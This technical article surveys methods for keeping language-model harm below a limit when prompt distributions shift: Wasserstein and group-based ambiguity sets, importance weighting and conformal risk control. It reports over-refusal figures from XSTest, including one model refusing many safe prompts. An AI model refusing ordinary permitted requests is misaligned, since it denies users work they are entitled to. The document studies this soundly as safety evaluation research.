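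With paraphrase sets, the developer lists for each prompt x a set S(x) of rewordings with the same meaning, including x itself. Suppose that moving to another member of the set costs 1 and leaving the set is impossible. A ball of radius ρ then lets a share ρ of the prompts arrive in their worst wording. If g(x) is the rise in cost from x to its worst paraphrase, the worst-case cost is

E_P[f] + ρ · CVaR at level ρ of g

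This is the easiest of the three balls to compute, because it needs only a list of paraphrases and an estimate of f for each. The worst-case estimate is too low if the list omits the worst wording. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that earlier work could hardly identify the worst wording from its perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) or from the model's preference. Paraphrases also keep the same subject, so this ball offers no protection if users start asking about something else.

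### Is the cost of a prompt smooth?

The dual becomes very simple if f cannot change faster than some rate L, known as a Lipschitz constant:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · D(x, x′) for all x and x′

At the price γ = L, no move pays, so the inner supremum is just f(x). The worst-case cost is then at most

E_P[f] + Lρ

If a developer knew L, they could enforce the worst-case constraint by lowering the ordinary limit from d to d − Lρ. In the example with the jailbreak at distance 4, L is 22.5 points per unit of distance, and the bound is exact up to ρ = 0.2, at which point every risky prompt has become a jailbroken one. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is also exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. Language models are not linear, and they probably have no useful L.

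One reason for doubt is that near-identical prompts can have opposite implications. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. One pair contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

However, a jump in the harmfulness of the request causes a jump in f only if the model complies with both requests. A model that refuses both has a low cost on both, as does one that helps with the first and refuses the second. All three patterns appeared in the 2023 tests. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. Mistral 7B, without a safety prompt, answered nearly all the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe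 ones. L therefore depends on the policy and tends to be largest for the models that most need a guarantee.

A single pair of nearby prompts with very different unsafe rates can greatly shrink the radius that the allowance covers. Suppose two prompts are 0.05 apart in an embedding and the model answers them unsafely 0% and 50% of the time. Then L is at least 10, and the allowance of 0.405 percentage points in the running example covers a radius of at most about 0.0004. Tests can reveal such pairs but cannot rule them out, so an L estimated from a sample is only a lower bound on the true value.

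There is some evidence that embedding distance helps predict how a model will behave. *Same Question, Different Words* compared rewordings of the same query and found that the worst-performing one was usually farther from the original, in Euclidean embedding distance, than paraphrases typically are from each other. Performance also dropped more when the distance was larger. But the paper measured task performance rather than harm, and it found a correlation, whereas the Lipschitz bound needs the inequality to hold for every pair.

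L also depends on the choice of embedding. If a sentence embedding gives two prompts the same vector but their costs differ, no finite L works. The language model's own vectors for each token avoid this collision, and its output probabilities vary continuously with them, so some finite L exists on a bounded region, though it may be far too large to use. Deeper hidden states raise another problem, since later layers and decoding can still produce unsafe text from a state that looks safe. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers hidden states towards a region that a classifier has learned to treat as safe, disclaims any worst-case guarantee.

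### Searching for the worst nearby prompt

Without a usable L, the developer has to find the supremum over x′ for each training prompt. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. Estimating f for each variant means generating several responses and scoring them. Gradients cannot guide the search directly because tokens are discrete, so researchers usually work with the embeddings, which are continuous.

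The cheaper substitute is a gradient penalty. Let h be the embedding of prompt x and δ a small change to it, so that f changes by approximately ∇f · δ. Suppose that the root-mean-square length of these changes is at most ρ, which corresponds to a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

worst-case cost ≈ E_P[f] + ρ √(E_P[‖∇f‖²])

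*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this form with a different loss. It relies on a theorem that the approximation error is of order 1/n when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The theorem addresses sampling noise and gives no bound at a fixed radius, which a developer needs for a real change in traffic. The penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at the training prompts, so it is zero if f is flat there, even if f jumps at a jailbreak some distance away.

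The approximation is even looser in practice. Averaging over the small batches on each processor made the penalty noisy, so Xu and colleagues dropped the square root, arguing that √x ≤ x when x is at least 1. When x is below 1, though, the new penalty is smaller than the one it replaces. They also tuned the coefficient as a hyperparameter, with values from 50 to 100 in one experiment and from 0.005 to 0.01 in others, so it can no longer be read as a radius and compared with a measured shift.

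The other substitute is to search for a harmful perturbation of each embedding. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, take several steps of gradient ascent on

loss(h + δ) − (γ/2) ‖δ‖²

with γ fixed in advance. Fixing γ does no harm to the guarantee, since every price gives a valid upper bound. Letting δ be any vector does none either, because the search then covers the embeddings of all real prompts along with many vectors that match no text. It only makes the bound more conservative. But the bound requires the true supremum, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak. The computed value can then fall below the real worst case.

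Jian and Yang also cap the length of each δ. If the search were exact, their objective would still bound the worst case over shifts in which every prompt moves by at most that length. It would no longer cover the shifts that a rare but powerful jailbreak produces, in which a few prompts move much farther, although the Wasserstein ball contains these shifts.

### How the radius grows with dimension

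Unlike a KL ball, a Wasserstein ball around a sample of prompts can contain P itself if the radius is large enough. For embeddings with m dimensions, where m is greater than 2, Liu and colleagues quote a bound on the probability that a sample of n prompts is farther than ρ from the true distribution, for ρ up to 1:

Prob[W(P, P_n) > ρ] ≤ C exp(−c n ρ^m)

Here P_n gives each sampled prompt equal probability, and C and c are constants that depend on P and m. To contain P with probability 1 − δ, this bound calls for a radius of

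ρ = (log(C/δ) / (c n))^(1/m)

which shrinks only as n^(−1/m). Halving it takes 2^m times as many prompts. With 10 dimensions that is 1,024 times as many, and with 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, it is about 10^231 times as many. Leaving the constants aside, going from one prompt to 100,000 reduces the radius by 68% in 10 dimensions and by 1.5% in 768.

Text embeddings probably do not fill all their dimensions, so samples would converge to the true distribution faster than the full dimension implies. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein dimension, which is a distribution's effective dimension and governs this rate. The paper applies it to distributions over tasks, so a developer would have to estimate it separately for prompts.

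As with the divergence balls, a smaller ball can correct for sampling error even if it doesn't contain P. For the Wasserstein ball, the margin depends on the Lipschitz constant of the cost instead of its standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues note that the margin can shrink as 1/√n whatever the dimension. Protecting against a real shift requires a larger radius. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a ball around the sample contains Q if its radius is at least W(Q, P) + W(P, P_n).

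### What existing methods put in the ball

Wasserstein DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, is a robust form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on human comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The Wasserstein ball is over the joint distribution of the prompt, the two responses and the label that records which response the annotator preferred. Prompts can shift within this ball, but its radius limits the combined shift in prompts, responses and labels. The method minimises a worst-case training loss and places no limit on harm.

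The experiments mostly changed the preferences rather than the prompts. In one, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels that favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it on mixtures increasingly weighted towards anger. Ordinary DPO performed worse as the weight on anger increased, while Wasserstein DPO and a KL version stayed stable. In another, they trained Llama models on the scores of one reward model and evaluated them on a public benchmark suite. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the score for following instructions was 0.55 under DPO, 0.62 under Wasserstein DPO and 0.74 under the KL version. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 0.08, 0.06 and 0.19 respectively. The KL version also needed less computation, because Wasserstein DPO requires two gradient computations per step. The KL version was the only robust method they ran on the 8-billion-parameter model.

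*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) places the ball over reward functions and uses the same prompt distribution for training and deployment. It minimises the worst-case regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward function. On held-out prompts, scored by a separate "gold" reward model, the method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a standard algorithm without the robust term, and 0.79 for optimising the worst-case reward instead of the regret. The method addresses errors in the learned reward, and the results also show that a worst-case objective can be so pessimistic that it performs worse than a non-robust one.

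Other recent work also does not place a Wasserstein ball over prompts. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) places its ball over numerical gaps between the rewards of two responses, and states that it does not move prompts or sentences. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies distributions over tasks that a model learns from examples in its context. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for instructions that work well under shifted inputs, but uses a divergence ball.

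The closest match is the method of Jian and Yang, which has a separate Wasserstein ball for prompts. Its ground distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings, with the response pair held fixed. Two further components allow for changes in the mix of groups and for flipped preference labels. To simulate a shift in prompts, Jian and Yang replaced words with synonyms and measured how often the model still ranked the preferred response higher. Their results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent, were:

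| Method | Average, no shift | Worst group, no shift | Average, synonyms | Worst group, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 83.17 | 76.98 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 85.08 | 82.20 |
| TPO, prompt component only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 84.69 | 81.05 |
| TPO, all components | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.47 | 82.56 |

The prompt component alone raised accuracy under synonym substitution by 1.5 points on average and by 4.1 points in the worst group. However, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.0 points when there was no shift, so much of the benefit may come from general regularisation. Wasserstein DPO did slightly better than the prompt component on the shifted prompts, without a ball dedicated to them. Synonym substitution is a mild test, since it leaves the subject and intent of a request almost unchanged.

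Applying the same idea to a cost constraint would take considerably more computation. The DPO loss depends on two fixed responses, so its gradient with respect to the prompt embedding is easy to compute. But f is computed from responses that change with the prompt, so each step of the search would need new responses and new cost scores. No published method appears to enforce a cost limit over a Wasserstein ball of prompts.

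## Ambiguity sets built from groups of prompts

A developer can avoid measuring distances between texts by sorting prompts into named groups, such as topics, languages, harm categories or types of user. Let p_g be the share of group g in training, and P_g the distribution of prompts inside it. The ambiguity set then contains mixtures of the form

Q(x) = Σ q_g P_g(x)

where the new shares q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. Only the shares change. Inside each group, prompts arrive in the same proportions as in training, so the worst case cannot single out the few prompts on which the model does worst.

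The expected cost under Q is Σ q_g f_g, where f_g is the average of f(x) over P_g. Computing it requires one average per group.

### One limit per group

If the shares can take any values, the worst case sends all traffic to the group with the highest f_g. The worst-case constraint is therefore the same as

f_g ≤ d for every group g

The model in the running example fails this test on risky prompts.

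In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) set one safety training constraint per harm category. They argue that applying a single safety score uniformly produces models that look safe on average but stay relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their algorithm, a variant of DPO, gives each category its own safety margin that adapts during training.

If each group contains only one prompt, every prompt has its own limit. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, train models this way, with a separate multiplier λ for each training example. Their safety experiment set a minimum refusal probability for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each safe prompt when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A cost model rated 96% of the trained model's responses to a separate evaluation set harmless. Two versions trained with average constraints reached 53% and 78%,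 and the 78% version had moved much further from the reference model on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence of 5, against 0.2 for the per-prompt version). On another task, ranking search results, tightening the average constraint did not remove the largest violations. Hounie and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to held-out examples, but they do not prove a bound for new prompts.

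In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of failing prompts without defining groups. During fine-tuning, the log-probability of the stored safe answer may fall by more than τ on at most a fraction α of the safety examples. They prove that limiting the average fall to μ does not guarantee this, because a fraction α can still exceed τ whenever ατ < μ. With α set to 5%, they report better results than earlier defences on three models fine-tuned on data that was half harmful. However, the constraint does not protect small groups. If 5% of the examples are in one language, the model could fail on all of them and still satisfy the constraint.

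### Bounded shares

A limit on every group guards against traffic that consists entirely of the worst group, which is usually far-fetched. If the developer can say that each share will stay between a lower bound l_g and an upper bound u_g, the worst case is the solution of a small linear program:

maximise Σ q_g f_g

subject to l_g ≤ q_g ≤ u_g for every g, and Σ q_g = 1

The worst-case group probabilities can be found by hand. Every group starts at its lower bound. The remaining probability goes to the group with the highest cost until it reaches its upper bound, then to the group with the next highest cost, and so on.

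Suppose that the risky share in the running example will stay between 2% and 8%, so that the ordinary share lies between 92% and 98%. The lower bounds use up 94% of the probability. The other 6 points go to the risky group, which brings it to 8%, and the worst-case cost is

0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 0.1% = 0.892%

The model meets its limit. The table shows how the width of the interval affects the result and how high the unsafe rate on risky prompts could go if the rate on ordinary prompts stayed at 0.1%.

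| Permitted share of risky prompts | Worst-case cost | Highest risky rate that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% only | 0.595% | 18.1% |
| 2% to 8% | 0.892% | 11.35% |
| 0% to 20% | 2.08% | 4.6% |
| 0% to 100% | 10% | 1% |

With two groups, the expected cost is linear in the risky group's share, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) use the same fact to study classifiers in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, and define fairness as insensitivity to changes in the groups' shares.

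### Topic CVaR

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) brought group reweighting to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They aimed to predict text accurately, with no safety constraint, and measured accuracy by perplexity, where lower is better. A model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. That perplexity rose to 43 when news made up 90% of the training text.

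The obvious remedy was to minimise CVaR over sentences, which protects every subset that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data. This proved too conservative, because the worst subset can consist of garbled sentences that resemble no real source. At α = 0.2, perplexity exceeded 80 whatever the mix of news and reviews. Oren and colleagues therefore applied the cap to topics instead:

q_g ≤ p_g/α for every topic g

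This is the linear program above with lower bounds of zero and upper bounds of p_g/α. The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. It was set to find ten topics, and each sentence was assigned to its most probable one.

Topic CVaR also changes the loss. News is harder to predict than reviews, so with the original loss the worst case put nearly all its weight on news, even where the model could hardly improve. Topic CVaR therefore subtracts a baseline from each topic's loss, estimated with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. A cost constraint probably shouldn't do this, because subtracting a baseline would loosen the limit on topics where harm is difficult to avoid, even though users are harmed just as much.

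With reviews at 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. These results came close to those of a version given the source of each sentence. Training became unstable at small α, so Oren and colleagues used α = 0.2 even when reviews made up less than 20% of the training text. At that setting, no topic could become more than five times as common, so reviews could go from 10% to only about half of the worst-case mixture. The test text was all reviews and therefore outside the ambiguity set, so the worst-case bound does not explain the measured gain there.

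### Guarantees when group shares change

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a finished classifier meets a limit, which Oren and colleagues did not do for their models. Its algorithms, called Shifty, check without any deployment data whether a fairness requirement will still hold after the shares of demographic groups change. They assume that everything inside each group stays the same.

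If the user knows the new shares, the test multiplies each held-out observation from group g by q_g/p_g. (Some fairness measures, such as a false-positive rate, cover only part of the population and need a slightly different weight.) The average of the weighted observations is an unbiased estimate of the average after the shift, and a Student's t bound allows for sampling error. If the user knows only an interval for each share, a numerical search finds the shares in those intervals that give the highest bound. As in HC-RLHF, the test returns "No Solution Found" if this bound does not meet the requirement.

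Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Earlier methods sometimes violated their fairness requirements after a shift, but Shifty's models did not, and with enough training data they were no less accurate. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling a fixed population, which guaranteed that their assumptions held. The experiments therefore support the bound when users describe the shift correctly, but don't show that users can do so. The paper warns that the guarantee may fail if the groups or intervals are wrong.

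### Using the test on prompts

The HC-RLHF test of Chittepu and colleagues needs only a small change to work in the same way. Each held-out prompt i from group g gets the weight w_i = q_g/p_g, and the bound becomes

upper bound(q) = mean of w_i c_i + t′ × s_w/√n

where s_w is the standard deviation of the weighted costs. The developer needs a group label for every held-out prompt, the training shares p_g, and an interval for each q_g. For an average cost, the bound is a convex function of the shares, so its maximum is at a corner of the permitted set. With a handful of groups, the developer can check every corner.

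The earlier sample of 4,000 held-out prompts produced 24 unsafe responses. This example assumes that 20 came from the 200 risky prompts and 4 from the 3,800 ordinary ones. With δ = 0.1, the original test gave a bound of 0.76%, and the model passed. If the risky share may rise to 8%, each risky prompt gets a weight of 1.6 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.97. The estimated cost is then 0.90% and the bound is 1.13%, so the model fails. Its true worst-case cost is 0.892%, which is within the limit, but 200 risky prompts are too few to establish this.

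At unsafe rates of 10% and 0.1%, passing would take about 19,000 prompts drawn in the training proportions. It is cheaper to choose the number of prompts from each group. The developer estimates each f_g separately and uses

upper bound(q) = Σ q_g f̂_g + t′ √(Σ q_g² s_g²/n_g)

where f̂_g, s_g and n_g are the mean, standard deviation and number of costs sampled from group g. With 3,000 prompts from each group, of which 300 risky and 3 ordinary ones get unsafe answers, the bound at a risky share of 8% is 0.98% and the model passes. (With only three unsafe answers among them, a careful developer would want more ordinary prompts.)

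Nobody appears to have published this version of the test for language models.

### Who draws the groups

An ambiguity set built from groups of prompts protects only against changes in the groups' shares. If the developer groups prompts by language, the guarantee covers a rise in Portuguese traffic but not a rise in questions about weapons within every language. Groups are useful when their shares are likely to change and their costs differ, and the developer has to guess at both.

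In practice a classifier would probably assign the labels, and even consistent mistakes would matter. Suppose it labels a fifth of the risky prompts as ordinary. When the true risky share rises from 5% to 8%, the labelled share rises from 4% to 6.4%. But the group labelled ordinary also contains more risky prompts, so its unsafe rate rises. Using the old group rates, the developer would calculate an expected cost of 0.83%, but the real figure would be 0.892%.

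Even with perfect labels, the mix of prompts inside a group can change. Suppose 60% of risky prompts are of a kind that the model answers unsafely 6% of the time, and the other 40% are of a harder kind that it answers unsafely 16% of the time. The average rate is 10%. If the risky share is 8% and all of it is the harder kind, the expected cost is 1.37%, although both group shares are within their intervals. With the risky share at 8%, the expected cost exceeds the limit once the harder kind makes up about 54% of risky prompts.

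Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, state that most real shifts are compound, with several parts of the distribution changing together. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, separately limit how far the distribution inside each group may move, and bound the resulting differences in outcomes between groups. Their measure ignores the groups' sizes, so it leaves out the changes that Shifty covers. A cost constraint can cover both kinds of change if each f_g in the linear program is replaced with its worst case over a ball around P_g. This again requires choosing a radius, now for every group.

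### Small groups and new ones

Splitting the risky prompts into the two kinds would solve the problem in that example, but finer groups need more data. With a limit of 1% and δ = 0.1, a model passes the exact test for a group if it gives no unsafe response to 230 prompts from that group. Testing the 14 harm categories of Safe RLHF would therefore take 3,220 prompts. Because a model must pass all 14 tests, one that breaks any of the limits has at most a 10% chance of passing, without a correction for multiple tests. But a model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit, would also pass all 14 tests only about 4% of the time.

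Noisy estimates also disturb training, because a group that only appears bad may be given more weight. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained the ordinary way solved 33.9% of the mathematics problems in the worst group at the first attempt. A simple group-robust method raised this to 37.7%, but concentrated its weight on about 12 groups. A version that smoothed the estimates over time spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. The experiment is small and concerns correct answers rather than harm.

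Held-out data cannot help with a group that first appears after release. Its training share is zero, so the weight q_g/p_g is undefined, and nobody has measured its cost. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that the possible contexts for language systems are endless and that developers cannot anticipate them all in training. A cautious developer could reserve a share ε of traffic for unknown prompts and assume that the model answers all of them unsafely. If 8% of the remaining traffic is risky, the limit in the running example then holds only up to ε = 0.11%, or about one prompt in 900.

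## Importance weighting when deployment prompts can be sampled

Once a model is in use, the developer can usually collect some of the prompts that users send. These prompts are a sample from Q, so the developer can estimate the expected cost under Q instead of guarding against every distribution in a set. Importance weighting does this by weighting each training prompt according to how much more or less common it is in deployment than in training.

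The importance weight of a prompt is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). If P gives some probability to every prompt that Q can produce, then

E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x)) f(x) = E_P[w(x) f(x)]

and the cost constraint for deployment becomes

E_P[w(x) f(x)] ≤ d

Setting f to 1 everywhere shows that the weights average 1 under P. The derivation also assumes covariate shift, which leaves f unchanged.

Suppose that 20% of deployed prompts in the running example are risky. A risky prompt then has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The weighted average over the training mix is

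0.05 × 4 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.1% = 2.08%

which is the expected cost under Q.

Training multiplies the harm penalty by the weight, so the policy is trained to maximise r − λw(x)c, and harm on a risky prompt counts almost five times as much as the same harm on an ordinary one. This gives the best policy for the training distribution, subject to a limit on harm under the deployment distribution. A developer who wants the best policy for the deployment distribution would also weight the reward and the KL penalty. For the idealised policy described earlier, the weights then cancel and only λ changes.

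The developer can also avoid weights by running the model on the deployment prompts, scoring the responses with the cost model and averaging the scores. Weighting is useful mainly when those scores are hard to get. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) gives two such cases, one where the existing scores came from human annotators, who are expensive, and one where the new prompts are too objectionable to have anyone score them. Scores might also be hard to get if a privacy policy lets the developer keep embeddings of users' prompts but not the text.

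### What unequal weights cost

A weighted sample is usually less informative than an unweighted one of the same size. The common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E_P[w²]

Because the weights average 1, E_P[w²] equals 1 + χ²(Q ‖ P), so the effective sample size falls as the chi-squared divergence grows. In the running example, E_P[w²] is about 1.47, so 4,000 held-out prompts have an effective sample size of about 2,700, or 68% of the actual number.

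Rejection sampling uses the same weights to build an ordinary sample from Q. The developer keeps each prompt with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight. The probability of drawing and keeping a prompt x is then P(x)w(x)/b = Q(x)/b, so the kept prompts follow Q, and the share kept is 1/b. With b = 4, the developer keeps about 25% of the 4,000 prompts, made up of all 200 risky ones and about 800 of the 3,800 ordinary ones. The developer can then run any standard test, including the one in HC-RLHF, unmodified on the kept prompts.

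Weighting and rejection sampling are almost equally good for estimating the unsafe rate, although these figures suggest that weighting is far more efficient. The variance of a single weighted cost w·c is about 0.080, while the variance of a cost sampled directly from Q is about 0.020. The 4,000 weighted prompts therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 prompts from Q, which is how many rejection sampling keeps. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because its formula contains only the weights, not the costs. Nearly all the unsafe responses come from the risky prompts, which have the large weights, so rejection sampling loses little information about unsafe responses when it discards ordinary prompts.

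### Estimating the weights for text

Nobody can find Q(x)/P(x) by counting, since long prompts rarely recur. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell deployment prompts from training prompts. Let s(x) be the probability it assigns to x being from deployment, and let n_P and n_Q be the numbers of training and deployment prompts it learned from. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = s(x)/(1 − s(x)) × n_P/n_Q

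With equal numbers of prompts from each source, a perfect classifier in the running example would give risky prompts a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80% probability of coming from deployment. The odds are 4 to 1, which is the correct weight. Calculating this weight doesn't require cost scores for the deployment prompts.

*Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) used this method to predict how readers would respond to one kind of text from their responses to another. The researchers embedded each text with MPNet, a pre-trained sentence model, and trained a logistic regression on 10% of the texts of each kind. They then computed weights for the remaining 90% of the source texts and rescaled the weights to cancel the effect of the sample proportions.

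They also tried a language model in place of the classifier. They gave GPT-3 an instruction describing one of the two sources, such as "You are writing a positive statement", followed by the text. They used the probability GPT-3 assigned to the text in place of P(x) or Q(x), and took the ratio of the two as the weight. This method needs a description of the target, but no training data or target samples.

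Lin and colleagues tested both methods on three source-target pairs for which they knew the true average response in the target. As a baseline, they trained a model to predict responses on the source texts and used it to label the target texts. The table gives the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the target responses.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Sentences rated for emotion | Hate speech, Reddit to Gab |
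|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, no weights | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Classifier weights | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| GPT-3 weights | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

The Amazon result for the classifier is a best case, because Lin and colleagues constructed that shift and used the true probabilities instead of estimated ones. Reddit to Gab is the only shift they did not construct, and there the classifier reduced the error by about a quarter. The GPT-3 weights did much better on emotion and much worse on hate speech, where the estimate from these weights was close to the truth on average but varied widely between resamples.

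Lin and colleagues attribute this instability to the tiny probability of any particular text, which makes the ratio sensitive to small differences. If one instruction makes each token of a 100-token prompt 5% more probable than the other does, the weight is 1.05^100, or about 130. A classifier avoids this problem by estimating the ratio directly.

### Prompt Risk Control

An estimated weight can be wrong, and a safety test has to allow for that. Zollo and colleagues built such an allowance into a procedure for choosing a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's input. (In their paper, "prompts" are these system prompts, and the user inputs x are "queries".) For each candidate, the procedure computes an upper bound on a statistic of the loss, such as its mean, median or CVaR, and returns the candidates whose bounds are acceptable. When the scored prompts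 come from P but the model will face Q, it works as follows for the statistics based on quantiles:

1. A classifier compares scored prompts from P with unscored ones from Q. From its output, the procedure computes an interval for every weight, such that all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ_w. It uses the midpoints as estimates.
2. Rejection sampling with these estimates selects a subset of the scored prompts that approximately follows Q.
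3. From this subset, the procedure computes an upper bound on every quantile of the loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It raises that bound to allow for errors in the weights. If ε is the width of the widest interval, it subtracts ε/(1 − ε) from the lower bound on the loss's cumulative distribution function.
5. It reads the bound on the chosen statistic from the corrected quantiles. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

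The correction in step 4 can be large. If the widest interval has a width of 0.1, the correction is 11 percentage points, and the bound on the median comes from the 61st percentile of the subset or higher. For a limit on the unsafe rate, the 11 points are added directly to the bound. The model in the running example has only 0.405 percentage points to spare even without a shift, so it could pass only if every interval were narrower than about 0.004.

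Zollo and colleagues tested the procedure on a shift from everyday requests to attacks, using 40,000 scored samples from Anthropic's public helpful-harmless dataset and 38,961 unscored queries from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. The classifier was a small neural network trained on embeddings of 8,000 of these inputs. The model was Flan-T5-XXL (11.3 billion parameters), with a system prompt fixed in advance. With δ and δ_w both at 0.05, the bound on median toxicity should hold with 90% probability.

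| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Upper bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound corrected for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low, though only by about 6%. The corrected bound held, but it was about 18 times the measured value. Most of that gap is an allowance for uncertainty, because the shift itself barely changed the median. A developer with a limit of 0.025 could approve the system, but one with a limit of 0.01 would have to reject it, even though the system's true median is less than a tenth of that limit. The experiment is a single comparison, so it cannot show whether the bound holds 90% of the time.

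The median is a lenient measure of safety because it can stay low while almost half the responses are harmful. The toxicity scorer, Detoxify, was also given only the responses, without the prompts. In an example from the appendix, the model answers a question about poisoning a water supply with a polite offer to help. A cost model that scored each response together with its prompt would probably have measured a larger shift.

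### Weighted conformal risk control

Weights can also adjust a safeguard after training. Suppose a filter withholds responses that look harmful, and let θ be its strictness. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing θ from n scored examples. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i, between 0 and 1. Without a shift, the rule picks the smallest θ for which

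(Σ Lᵢ(θ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ d

where the added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next prompt. The expected loss on that prompt, averaged over the random choice of examples as well, is then at most d. This is weaker than the guarantee of HC-RLHF, which limits the chance of ending up with an unsafe model. When the prompt distribution shifts, the rule for a new prompt x becomes

(Σ w(xᵢ) Lᵢ(θ) + w(x)) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ d

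Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the classifier's odds can serve as the weights. The strictness now depends on the new prompt. With 4,000 examples whose weights average 1 and a limit of 1%, any prompt with a weight above about 40 gets the strictest setting, because its own term already exceeds the limit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the weights are unbounded. However, it requires correct weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues left estimated weights to future research.

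The rule also requires a loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. A loss that counts needless refusals as well as harm breaks this condition, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the expected loss then comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the damage when the developer chooses among m settings. They assume known weights no larger than W, and a last setting that is safe by some margin under Q. The expected loss then exceeds the limit by at most

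W × [ √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))) ]

plus a term that shrinks exponentially with n. With 100 settings and 10,000 examples, the bracket is 1.8 percentage points. At W = 4 the possible excess is 7.1 points, seven times the limit in the running example, and bringing it down to 0.1 points would take about 51 million examples. The formula is loose for rare harms because it depends on the range of the loss and ignores its variance. If the weights are estimates, the weighted loss for any fixed setting is off by at most E_P|ŵ − w|, but Aldirawi and colleagues do not extend the guarantee to a setting chosen with them.

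Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, decide for each prompt whether to release the model's answer. They compute a non-negative number E, called a risk-adjusted e-value, for which the expected product of E and the unknown loss L is at most 1. The system releases the answer if E ≥ 1/d. Each released answer then contributes a loss L of at most d·E·L, so the expected loss from released answers is at most d. Under a shift, this bound holds for any sample size if the importance weights are known, but only in the limit if they are estimated, as the estimates converge to the true weights. If the developer also calibrates the weights against a model of the expected loss, the bound holds in the limit when either the weights or that model converges to the truth.

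### Certifying a model with estimated weights

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much is lost to estimation in practice. It considers a question-answering system that must answer at least a share β of deployment questions and get at most a share α of its answers wrong. The minimum share matters for safety limits too, because a model that refuses nearly everything satisfies any cap on harm. The developer has scored examples from P and unscored questions from Q. The procedure either certifies that the system meets both requirements or refuses to certify it.

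When the weights are known, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the slack, which is the largest share of prompts the system could answer within the error limit minus the share it must answer. Halving the slack roughly quadruples the required number of both scored and unscored examples.

If the developer knows only that no weight exceeds some bound, certification can be impossible with any amount of data. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove this for α = β = ½. For every sample size, there is a case in which the system has a fixed amount of slack, but no procedure that rarely makes false certifications can reliably certify it. The bound does not determine which questions become more common, and these could be the ones the system gets wrong.

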